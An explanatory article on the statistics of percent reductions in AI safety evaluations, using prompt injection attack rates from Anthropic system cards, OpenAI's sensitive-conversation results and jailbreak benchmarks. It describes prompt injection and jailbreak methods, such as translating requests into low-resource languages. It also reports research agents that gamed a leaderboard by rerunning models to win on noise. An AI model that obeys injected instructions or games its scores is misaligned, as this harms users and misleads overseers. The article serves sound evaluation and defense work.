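# Confidence intervals for percent reductions in AI safety evaluations when baseline failure rates are near zero

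## Percent reduction, baseline rate and confidence interval

A percent reduction is the drop in a rate divided by the starting rate. AI developers often use it to report how much less often attacks succeed after they add a safeguard or replace an old model with a new one. When the starting rate is close to zero, the percentage depends on very few observed failures, so rerunning the same evaluation could give a quite different result. A confidence interval is a range around the percentage that expresses this uncertainty.

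Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results published with the model on July 24, includes an example from computer use, where the model works directly in a graphical interface. The evaluation measured how well the model resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction as though the user had given it.

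The attacker was Shade, an adaptive red-teaming tool from Gray Swan that probes a model by attacking it. Shade's agents combine search, reinforcement learning and human insight to get better at exploiting a model's weaknesses. Anthropic let Shade optimize directly against 14 test scenarios with 200 attempts at each, for a total of 2,800 attempts per configuration. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the target deployment and they risk being detected each time they try again.

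Anthropic tested a set of probes that inspect the output of the model's tools before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. It measured Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with and without these safeguards, and with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it responds.

| Model and mode | Attack success rate without probes | Attack success rate with probes | Implied successes in 2,800 | Change |
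|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 0.25% | 15 to 7 | 53% reduction |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.39% | 0.43% | 11 to 12 | 9% increase |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.14% | 5.11% | 200 to 143 | 29% reduction |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 6.21% | 3.75% | 174 to 105 | 40% reduction |

Anthropic published the rates, and the last two columns are calculated from them. With 2,800 attempts, each success changes the rate by 0.036 percentage points, so only one whole number of successes rounds to each published rate.

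With the probes, successful attacks on Opus 5 fell by about half, from 15 to 7, when the model was thinking and rose slightly, from 11 to 12, when it was not. Anthropic points out that the increase is a single additional success and calls the difference "not distinguishable from noise", but it makes no such comment about the fall. The two counts for the fall total 22, one fewer than the 23 for the increase. A gap of eight is better evidence than a gap of one, but how much better depends on the counts and cannot be judged from the percentages alone.

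### Four ways to compare two failure rates

A failure is one graded trial in which the model does what the evaluation counts as bad, including a successful attack. The failure rate is the probability of a failure per trial, usually called the attack success rate when the trials are attacks. The baseline condition is the older or unprotected system, and the treated condition is the newer or protected one. The same system can be the baseline in one comparison and the treated condition in another. Opus 5 without probes is the baseline for measuring what the probes add, but the treated condition when it is compared with Opus 4.8. In that second comparison, with thinking on and no probes, Opus 5 had 15 successful attacks against it and Opus 4.8 had 200, a reduction of 92.5%.

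Write p₀ for the baseline failure rate and p₁ for the treated failure rate. An evaluation never observes these probabilities. It estimates each one by dividing the number of failures, x, by the number of trials, n. Four measures then compare the two conditions, with values here for Opus 5 with thinking:

| Measure | Definition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.467 |
| Percent reduction | 100 × (1 − p₁ / p₀) | 53.3% |
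| Absolute reduction | p₀ − p₁ | 0.286 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 0.465 |

Because both conditions had 2,800 attempts, the number of attempts cancels and the risk ratio is 7/15, or 0.467, a reduction of 53.3%. Dividing the rounded rates, 0.25% by 0.54%, gives 0.463 and a reduction of 53.7%, so at rates this low even rounding to the second decimal place slightly changes the result. The percent reduction is 1 minus the risk ratio, expressed as a percentage, and it is negative when failures increase. In the results without thinking, for example, the risk ratio is 12/11, or 1.09, and the percent reduction is −9%.

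Absolute reduction is measured in percentage points, and readers easily confuse it with percent reduction because both can be written with a percent sign. Eight fewer successes in 2,800 attempts is an absolute reduction of 0.29 percentage points, or one attack prevented per 350 attempts. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes achieved a smaller percent reduction (28.5%) but an absolute reduction about seven times as large (2.04 percentage points). Neither measure is always the right one. A percent reduction gives the fraction of failures a safeguard removes, but not how many failures there were without it.

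The odds ratio needs more explanation, since few people think in odds. The odds of a failure are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Statisticians use the odds ratio a great deal because logistic regression, the standard regression model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces its results in that form. It relates to the risk ratio through a simple identity:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

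If both failure rates are small, the numerator and denominator of the last factor are both close to one, so the risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal. The proportional gap between them is the absolute reduction divided by 1 − p₁. For Opus 5 with thinking, the gap is only 0.29%, with a risk ratio of 0.467 and an odds ratio of 0.465. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, it is about 2%, with a risk ratio of 0.715 and an odds ratio of 0.700.

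The risk ratio and the odds ratio differ noticeably when failure rates are high. In a browser-use evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic found attack success rates of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5, both with thinking. The risk ratio is 0.117 and the odds ratio is 0.084, so confusing the two would misstate the remaining risk by more than a quarter. When baselines are well under 1%, a method built for odds ratios can be used for risk ratios with almost no loss of accuracy.

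### Counts of rare failures

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failing and that the trials are independent of one another. The number of failures in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, under which the probability of exactly x failures is

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The average count over many evaluations is np, and the standard deviation, which measures how much counts typically differ from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). If the true failure rate were exactly 15 in 2,800, the standard deviation would be 3.86. An evaluator who reran the same test could see 11 failures or 19 even though the model had not changed.

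When p is small and n is large, a simpler distribution gives practically the same answers. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events and has a single parameter, the expected count λ = np:

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λˣ / x!

The Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of √λ. With λ = 15, this is 3.87, compared with 3.86 for the binomial, and the probability of seeing exactly 15 failures is 10.24% under the Poisson and 10.27% under the binomial. The Poisson distribution depends on the number of trials only through the expected count, so it is the same whether 15 failures are expected from 2,800 attempts or from 280,000.

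A Poisson calculation also supports Anthropic's remark about noise. If the probes had no effect on Opus 5 without thinking, and the expected number of successes was 11.5 in both conditions, the two totals would still differ in about 92% of evaluations. The protected condition would have the worse total in about 46%.

Both distributions assume that trials are independent and have the same failure probability. This is a strong assumption for an evaluation that repeats a few scenarios many times, and all of Opus 5's successes in each configuration came from one of the 14 scenarios. The simple models are still the right place to start, because the problem with small counts arises even when their assumptions hold.

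### Failures set the precision

A standard error is an estimate of the standard deviation of a measurement over repeated evaluations. For a count of x rare failures it is about √x. Dividing by the count itself gives the relative standard error:

√x / x = 1/√x

The failure rate has the same relative error as the failure count, because dividing by a known number of trials scales the estimate and its error equally. The relative standard error is 26% for fifteen failures and 38% for seven. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, the same number of attempts, 2,800, produced 200 failures without probes and 143 with them, giving relative standard errors of 7% and 8%. The evaluations were the same size and used the same attack tool. Opus 4.8's percent reduction is measured more precisely because the model failed more often.

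A percent reduction can be imprecise even when an evaluation has many trials, because its precision depends on the relative error of the two rates. The 0.54% rate comes from 2,800 attempts and has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points, but that is about a quarter of the rate itself. An evaluator needs about 100 failures to bring the relative standard error of one rate down to 10%. That takes 1,400 attempts at a failure rate of 7.14% and nearly 19,000 at 0.54%.

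The percent reduction was easier to estimate in an earlier browser-use test, which had a higher baseline rate. In a post about prompt injection defenses, Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of about 82%. The attacker was different, but the test was similar in size, with roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each rate. That implies between 176 and 256 baseline failures, and a relative standard error of 6% to 8% in the baseline rate, the denominator of the percent reduction.

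Newer models produce fewer failures to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September as the successor to Opus 5, reports that the new model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. If developers keep the number of attempts fixed, each drop in the baseline failure rate makes the next percent reduction harder to measure.

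### What a confidence interval claims

The relative standard error gives a quick sense of scale, and a confidence interval gives a definite range. For the 15 successes against Opus 5, one way to build the interval is to find the expected counts that could reasonably have produced 15. If the expected count were 8.4, an evaluation would yield 15 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. If it were 24.7, an evaluation would yield 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The counts between these values are compatible with the result at the 95% level, and dividing by 2,800 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.30% to 0.88% for the baseline failure rate. The upper end is further from the estimate than the lower end, which is typical of small counts because a count cannot fall below zero but has plenty of room to rise.

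A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated evaluations. With 95% coverage, they do so in 95 out of 100 evaluations on average. Any particular interval either contains the true value or misses it, and nobody can tell which from a single evaluation. The true value here is the success rate that the same attacker would approach over endless attempts, on the same scenarios and with the same grading. A more skilled attacker would have a different success rate, which the interval doesn't account for.

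When failures are rare, a confidence interval's actual coverage can be far below its nominal coverage. The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed count. If the true failure rate is 1 in 4,000, the expected number of failures in 2,800 attempts is 0.7, and about half of all evaluations of that size will have none. In those evaluations, the estimate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate. The interval's actual coverage is therefore about 50% instead of 95%.

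### From the risk ratio to the percent reduction

Most interval methods for comparing two rates give an interval for the risk ratio, which then has to be converted to an interval for the percent reduction. If the interval for the risk ratio runs from L to U, the interval for the percent reduction runs from 100 × (1 − U) to 100 × (1 − L). The ends swap because a higher risk ratio means a smaller reduction.

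For Opus 5 without thinking, where the counts went from 11 to 12, a standard large-sample method gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of about 0.48 to 2.47. This corresponds to a percent reduction between −147% and 52%, so the evaluation is compatible with probes halving the number of successful attacks and also with attacks succeeding more than twice as often with them. For the change from 15 to 7, the same method gives a percent reduction between −14% and 81%, which still includes no effect.

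Negative values as large as −147% are possible because a percent reduction has no lower limit. The risk ratio cannot go below zero, so a percent reduction cannot exceed 100%, but the risk ratio can rise without limit. If failures double, the percent reduction is −100%, and if they increase tenfold it is −900%. Halving and doubling the risk ratio undo each other, yet they appear as percent reductions of 50% and −100%. An interval for a percent reduction will usually extend much further below the estimate than above it, and a single "plus or minus" figure cannot show this asymmetry.

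## What a published percent reduction compares

The confidence interval for Opus 5's fall from 15 successful attacks to 7 applies only to the evaluation Anthropic ran. With other scenarios or another baseline, the true percent reduction would be different, and a very narrow interval around the old value could exclude it.

The estimand of a percent reduction is the true quantity being estimated. Four choices determine it: which trials the evaluator runs, which system serves as the baseline, how many attempts count as one trial, and what the judge (the model, rule or person that grades the trials) counts as a failure. Developers often publish a reduction without stating all four, so readers can't tell which quantity a confidence interval would apply to.

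### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), posted later that month, reports as its headline result that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the behavior the company wants. OpenAI measured the change in production traffic, in clinicians' ratings, and in an automated evaluation.

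| Domain | Reduction in production traffic | Reduction in clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Compliant responses, automated evaluation | Reduction in failures, automated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

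OpenAI reported the automated results as compliance rates, which the last column converts to percent reductions in non-compliance. For mental health, the share of non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 1 − 8/73, or 89%.

Someone who wants to know how much the update improved responses about mental health can therefore pick 39%, 65% or 89%. Each percentage estimates a different quantity, and sampling noise does not explain the spread. The automated evaluation, which gave the 89% figure, used more than 1,000 conversations. Assuming exactly 1,000 independent conversations for each model, a standard large-sample interval for that figure runs from 86% to 91%, well above the other two.

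The reductions use different baselines. OpenAI compared the update with the August 15 version of GPT-5 in production and in the automated evaluation, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. Surprisingly, the reduction was smaller relative to the older model. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did, or the clinicians may have applied a different standard from the automated graders. Clinician ratings of the August model would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI did not publish any.

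The trials also differ. OpenAI chose the automated test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The production figure covers real conversations, which OpenAI first has to find. It estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Which conversations are in the production comparison therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI tunes its detector.

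For self-harm, the production and automated results also differ in the treated condition. The 65% reduction in production reflects the new model plus additional safeguards that OpenAI rolled out, while the automated result of 61% is for the model alone. The percentages are close, but that could easily be a coincidence.

The criterion for failure also differed. In production and in the automated evaluation, a response failed if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, which are detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior. The clinicians judged whether a response was undesirable, and they could find a response acceptable even if it did not fully comply. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

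OpenAI gives no interval for any of these results. It does report sample sizes for the clinicians' ratings, but an interval can't be calculated from them without the number of baseline failures. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so each one appears to count both models' responses together. Suppose each model produced half of the 677 mental health responses and all the responses were independent. If the clinicians found half of GPT-4o's responses undesirable, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction is 26% to 50%. If they found a tenth of them undesirable, the interval is −3% to 64%.

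A companion document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives scores to three decimal places. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976, which are reductions in failures of 90% and 95%. These look like the post's automated results before they were truncated to whole percentages. The self-harm results do not match the post's. Scores on the addendum's two self-harm sets rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890, for reductions of 47% and 44%. The post's baseline of 77% is below both of the addendum's baselines, so no average of the two sets can produce it. It must come from other conversations or another criterion. For self-harm alone, OpenAI's published results support reductions of 44%, 47%, 52%, 61% and 65%.

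### Headroom closed is a percent reduction

Some researchers report how far a safety score rose instead of how far failures fell. Chen, Wen and Kirchner use such a measure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose ways of training bad behavior out of small open-weight models. The ten target behaviors included sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They tested each proposal by training a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and then scoring it on three to five safety benchmarks.

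The study's main measure is the "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the new method closes:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the score is the share of trials without a failure, the baseline is 1 − p₀ and the new score is 1 − p₁. The numerator becomes (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₀), or p₀ − p₁, and the denominator becomes p₀. Therefore

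headroom closed = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = 1 − p₁ / p₀

which is the percent reduction in failures, written as a fraction. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 25% of its headroom, and its failures fall by 25%, from 40% of trials to 30%. OpenAI's rise in compliance from 27% to 92% closes 89%. Where a benchmark's score is something other than a pass rate, the same algebra holds with the average shortfall from a perfect score in place of the failure rate.

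Headroom closed therefore has the same weak point, because its denominator is the baseline failure rate, which is tiny when the untrained model already scores close to 1. Chen and colleagues accept a benchmark for a given model only if the untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9 and the benchmark has at least 25 independently graded samples. For prompts generated from templates, they count the underlying scenarios, so an evaluator cannot reach 25 by rewording the same few situations. They set the lower limit of 0.05 because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some capability, which is a different problem from misbehavior. They require 25 samples to keep sampling noise low enough for a real gain to show.

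They explain the 0.9 ceiling as leaving room for improvement. It also keeps the denominator, the baseline failure rate, above 10%. The benchmarks average about 200 examples. At that size, changing one response from a failure to a success raises headroom closed by 1.25 percentage points if the baseline is 0.6, by 5 points if it is 0.9, and by 50 points if it is 0.99, where there are only two failures. None of the Opus computer-use baselines in Anthropic's system card would fall under the ceiling. Even Opus 4.8 with thinking, which failed in 7.14% of attempts, scores 0.93.

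The rules protect small benchmarks much less. They allow a baseline of 0.88 on 25 samples, which is three failures, so one response accounts for a third of the headroom.

Chen and colleagues also warn about how they chose their best results. The agents' top method for each behavior is the best of roughly 150 they scored, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose, for example, that all 150 methods are equally good and that each cuts failures from 40% to 30%, a true reduction of 25%. On one benchmark of 200 examples, with the baseline known exactly, each estimated reduction has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The highest of 150 estimates lies about 2.6 standard errors above the truth on average, so the winning method would appear to cut failures by about 46%. An ordinary 95% interval around 46% runs from roughly 32% to 61%, which excludes the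 true 25%. The bias in the actual study is probably smaller, because the agents' score combines several benchmarks through a geometric mean and the methods do differ in quality.

Of 1,601 methods, the researchers confirmed 39 as attempts to cheat. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, although the method already worked.

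Testing on fresh data removes this bias. Chen and colleagues tested each leaderboard's top method on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and for all ten behaviors that method beat the untrained model. Because they then used these held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, they kept a separate automated audit, which they did not use for selection, as the final test.

### One attempt or fifteen

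Opus 5's system card includes a second prompt injection test, which uses a fixed set of attacks instead of an adaptive attacker. Anthropic built this benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes and other developers. It builds on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian et al., 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, and Anthropic kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well from one model to another. The published rate is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

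| Attempts allowed | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Percent reduction | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 60% | 44% to 73% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 2.0% | 64% | 62% to 65% |

Because of rounding, a rate published as 0.5% can be anything from 0.45% to 0.55%, and 0.2% can be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 44% (1 − 0.25/0.45) to 73% (1 − 0.15/0.55), and sampling error adds further uncertainty. Anthropic does not give the counts behind the rates. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once and all counted equally, the published rates would imply 6 successes against Opus 4.8 and 2 against Opus 5, and the large-sample confidence interval for the reduction would run from −65% to 93%.

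Rounding hardly affects the reduction for 15 attempts, but that reduction applies to a more persistent attacker. The two percentages happen to be close here. In other comparisons in the same system card, whether a safeguard seems to help depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In coding environments, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added its probes to Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, the number of successful attempts implied by the published rates fell from 36 to 33, a reduction of 8%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11, an increase of 38%. For Opus 5 with thinking, the probes cut successful attempts from 45 to 14 and scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4, both reductions of 69%.

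Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, so attacks succeeded 54% less often against Sol than against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions. Average success rates there were 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so attacks succeeded 28% more often against Sol than against Luna. The two sets of results may not conflict, because they come from different attacks in different environments.

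The Gray Swan comparison also doesn't hold safeguards fixed. Anthropic tested Claude models without additional safeguards and tested other developers' models through their public endpoints, which may have included them. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% is 90% lower than Sol's 20.0%, but Anthropic doesn't know what safeguards Sol had.

### Prompts chosen because the baseline failed

Evaluators often build a test set from an earlier model's failures, since prompts that no model gets wrong provide little information. Choosing prompts this way can produce a percent reduction even if the newer model is no better than the earlier one.

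Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. A first run produces about 50 failures, and the evaluator keeps those 50 prompts as a hard test set with a recorded baseline failure rate of 100%. If the evaluator reruns the unchanged model on this set, each prompt still has a 5% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is 2.5, a "reduction" of 95%. This is regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. With three failures in the rerun, an exact 95% interval for the reduction runs from 83% to 99%, although the true reduction is zero.

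Real prompts are not all equally likely to fail, which weakens the effect. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, it enters the test set with probability pᵢ and fails again with probability pᵢ. The expected failure rate in the rerun is therefore

Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 5% of the time. The first run produces about 50 failures. If only those prompts are rerun on the same model, about 5% of them fail again, an apparent reduction of 95%. Suppose instead that 25 of the prompts always fail and the other 975 fail 2.6% of the time. The first run still produces about 50 failures, but about 26 of them recur, so the apparent reduction is 49%.

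Language models seem to have both stable and unstable failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran harmful requests under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how much the responses vary). Among 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant response, the median expected number of queries to get the first compliant response was two, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one half. At that probability, selecting prompts because they failed once would create an apparent reduction of around 50%.

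Which prompts count as failing also depends on how many times the evaluator runs each one. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one of the models tested failed at least once on 771 of 5,694 prompts when each was run five times. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, it failed at least once on 1,554, although the overall failure rate barely changed.

An evaluator can remove the effect of luck by rerunning the baseline on the chosen prompts and discarding the results used to choose them. Rerunning does not help if the prompts target weaknesses that only one model has. For example, two models might each fail on a different 5% of all prompts, with no overlap, and fail on those prompts in every run. On a test set built from the first model's failures, the first model would fail on every prompt and the second on none. The percent reduction would be 100%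 however many times the evaluator reran both, even though the models fail equally often across all prompts.

Anthropic flags this problem in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which was released before Opus 5. It marks the Gray Swan benchmark results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because both models were targets in the competition that supplied the attacks. It adds a similar note to its coding evaluation, because Shade had trained against Sonnet 4.6 and other models. In that evaluation, the attack success rate with thinking was 12.71% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% for Sonnet 5, a 98% reduction.

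The attacker's training is probably not the main reason for that gap. Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a live contest in which expert red-teamers attacked a set of models without knowing which was which. In the coding scenarios, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Sonnet 5, a reduction of about 97%. Across all scenarios, the rates were 1.41% and 0.19%, a reduction of 87%.

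The bias can also favor the other developer. Gray Swan used Shade to test the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report advises caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Claude models. Such an attacker should do relatively well against Claude and make other models look safer than they are.

OpenAI's new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance raise the same question, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The August model scored 0.273 and 0.507 on these sets instead of zero, so the reductions of 90% and 95% are not purely an artifact like the one in the example above. They are still far larger than the reductions on the eleven older sets in the same table, which range from −12% to 58%. The choice of cases could explain the difference, and so could training aimed at these behaviors.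 OpenAI published no results that would separate the two explanations.

### When attack success rates are not comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often have no sound basis for comparing attack success rates. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the true quantities behind the rates. The second, measurement validity, is that the published rates must measure those quantities. Confidence intervals don't show whether either condition is met, because they cover only the variation from one sample to the next.

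Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. Nobody would accept the difference as evidence for the new treatment, however many patients were in the trial. They found a comparison of this kind in a well-known jailbreaking study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The rival method got one response per harmful request, while the new attack drew 392 and passed the most promising one to the judge. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses include at least one success 98% of the time.

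Differences in the number of attempts distort percent reductions in the same way. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluator who allows one attempt correctly reports a 50% reduction. An evaluator who allows 392 attempts correctly reports a 12% reduction, because the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 98% to 86%.

Even when two failure rates are defined the same way, they may not measure unsafe behavior accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the set's political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering the acceptable prompts raises a model's attack success rate even though the answers aren't unsafe.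 The comparison is also less reliable if the judge's error rate differs between the two systems.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success criterion alone can change a measured success rate. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and graded the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences scored responses for risk, and a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% when the language model graded them. The researchers reviewed the responses of one target, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back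 into English.

Their results also allow a comparison of two models under a single attack, PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. With Vicuna as the baseline and Llama 2 as the treated condition, the percent reduction depends on the judge:

| Judge | Successes against Vicuna, of 50 | Successes against Llama 2, of 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 48 | 44 | 8% reduction |
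| Trained classifier | 22 | 30 | 36% increase |
| Language model with written criteria | 17 | 4 | 76% reduction |

With 50 requests per model, part of these differences is noise, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically significant. They also had no independent labels to show which judge was right. Without a stated criterion, a reader could not tell whether Llama 2 was safer or less safe than Vicuna, or by how much.

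The argument applies most strongly to comparisons across papers and developers, where several of these choices change at once, and much less when one evaluator changes one thing. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 with and without probes used the same model, scenarios, number of attempts and definition of success. Shade adapts to its target, so the individual attacks may have differed, but it followed the same procedure in both conditions. The comparison is coherent, and its main difficulty is the small number of successes, 15 in one condition and 7 in the other.

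## Why few baseline failures make the ratio unstable

The estimated risk ratio for Opus 5 with thinking, 7/15, is one random count divided by another. Each extra treated failure raises it by 1/15, but the effect of losing a baseline failure grows as the baseline count shrinks. With one treated failure, a drop from 15 baseline failures to 14 raises the ratio by 0.005, a drop from 3 to 2 raises it by 0.17, and a drop from 1 to 0 makes it undefined. *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits (Franz, 2007), attributes the unusual problems of ratios to this behavior near zero.

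Let λ be the expected number of baseline failures and R the true risk ratio, p₁/p₀. If both conditions have the same number of trials, the expected number of treated failures is Rλ and the estimated ratio is x₁/x₀. Suppose x₀ and x₁ are independent and follow Poisson distributions.

### Bias in the average ratio

An estimator is biased if its average over repeated evaluations differs from the true value. A failure count divided by the number of trials is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but the ratio of two such estimates is biased because it involves dividing by the baseline estimate, and 1/x is curved. If the baseline count is equally likely to be 4 or 6, it averages 5, but the average of 1/4 and 1/6 is about 0.208, which is more than 1/5. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any upward-curving function exceeds its value at the average input whenever the input varies.

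*Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011), a paper about measuring isotope ratios by counting ions, gives a short proof that the average of 1/x is greater than 1 divided by the average of x when x is positive and varies. The proof multiplies the average of x by the average of 1/x. Each pair of different values a and b contributes a/b + b/a, which is always more than 2. The product would equal 1 if every pair contributed exactly 2, so it must be more than 1.

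A Taylor expansion gives the size of the bias. Write the baseline count as λ(1 + ε), where ε is its relative error, with average zero and variance 1/λ. Then

1/x₀ = (1/λ) × (1 − ε + ε² − ε³ + …)

On average the ε term vanishes and the ε² term contributes 1/λ. Ogliore and colleagues carry the expansion further and find

average of x₁/x₀ ≈ R × (1 + 1/λ + 2/λ²)

At λ = 5, this inflates the ratio by about 28% on average, or 29% when calculated exactly, given at least one baseline failure. If the true reduction is 80%, the true ratio is 0.20, but the estimates average 0.258, a reduction of 74%. The bias therefore makes safeguards look less effective on average than they are. With 15 expected baseline failures and a true reduction of 53%, the average estimate is about 50%.

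In a single evaluation, this bias matters less than noise. With five expected baseline failures and one expected treated failure, the standard deviation of the estimated reduction is about 36 percentage points, six times the bias. Averaging the estimates from many small evaluations reduces the noise but not the bias. The true reduction here is 80%, but the average of twenty such estimates still tends toward 74%. Adding up the failures from all twenty evaluations before dividing gives an estimate that averages 79.8%.

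Ogliore and colleagues found that this mistake had produced a false discovery. Measurements of the Krymka meteorite had seemed to show traces of extinct iron-60, which would be evidence that material from a star had reached the early solar system. The original analysis averaged 100 or 200 separate ratios, each with only 15 to 100 counts in the denominator. When Ogliore and colleagues summed the counts before dividing, the signal was no longer distinguishable from zero.

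They recommend a correction called Beale's estimator when the remaining bias is too large for the question at hand. For rare failures and equal numbers of trials, it is almost the same as x₁/(x₀ + 1), whose average is R(1 − e^(−λ)), within 1% of the true ratio at λ = 5. For Opus 5, it gives 7/16, a reduction of 56% instead of 53%. Franz leaves such corrections out of his guide because in practice they do not seem to perform much better than the plain ratio. For a single evaluation, that judgment makes sense because the bias is small relative to the noise.

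### Skewed estimates

The average also hides a lopsided distribution. Suppose that the evaluator expects five baseline failures and happens to see one treated failure. The reported reduction then depends on luck in the baseline:

| Baseline failures | Chance of this count when five are expected | Reduction with one treated failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 80% |
| 9 | 3.6% | 89% |

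Three fewer baseline failures than expected lower the reduction by 30 points, but four more raise it by only 9.

The treated count varies too. If the true reduction is 80%, so that the evaluator expects one treated failure, 37% of evaluations have no treated failures and show a 100% reduction. About 58% show a reduction of 80% or more, but the average is 74% because a minority of evaluations have very poor results, including about 6% that show no reduction or an increase. A developer who runs one evaluation is therefore more likely than not to report a reduction at least as large as the true one, even though the average estimate is too low.

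Ogliore and colleagues used simulations to find how many counts a ratio needs before its distribution looks normal, meaning it has the symmetric bell shape that "plus or minus" error bars are based on. When they divided each measurement into ten cycles, the denominator needed about 600 counts per cycle, or 6,000 in total. They tested 10,000 simulated ratios at a time, enough to detect slight departures from normality, so 6,000 is more than most evaluations need, though it is also far more than 15.

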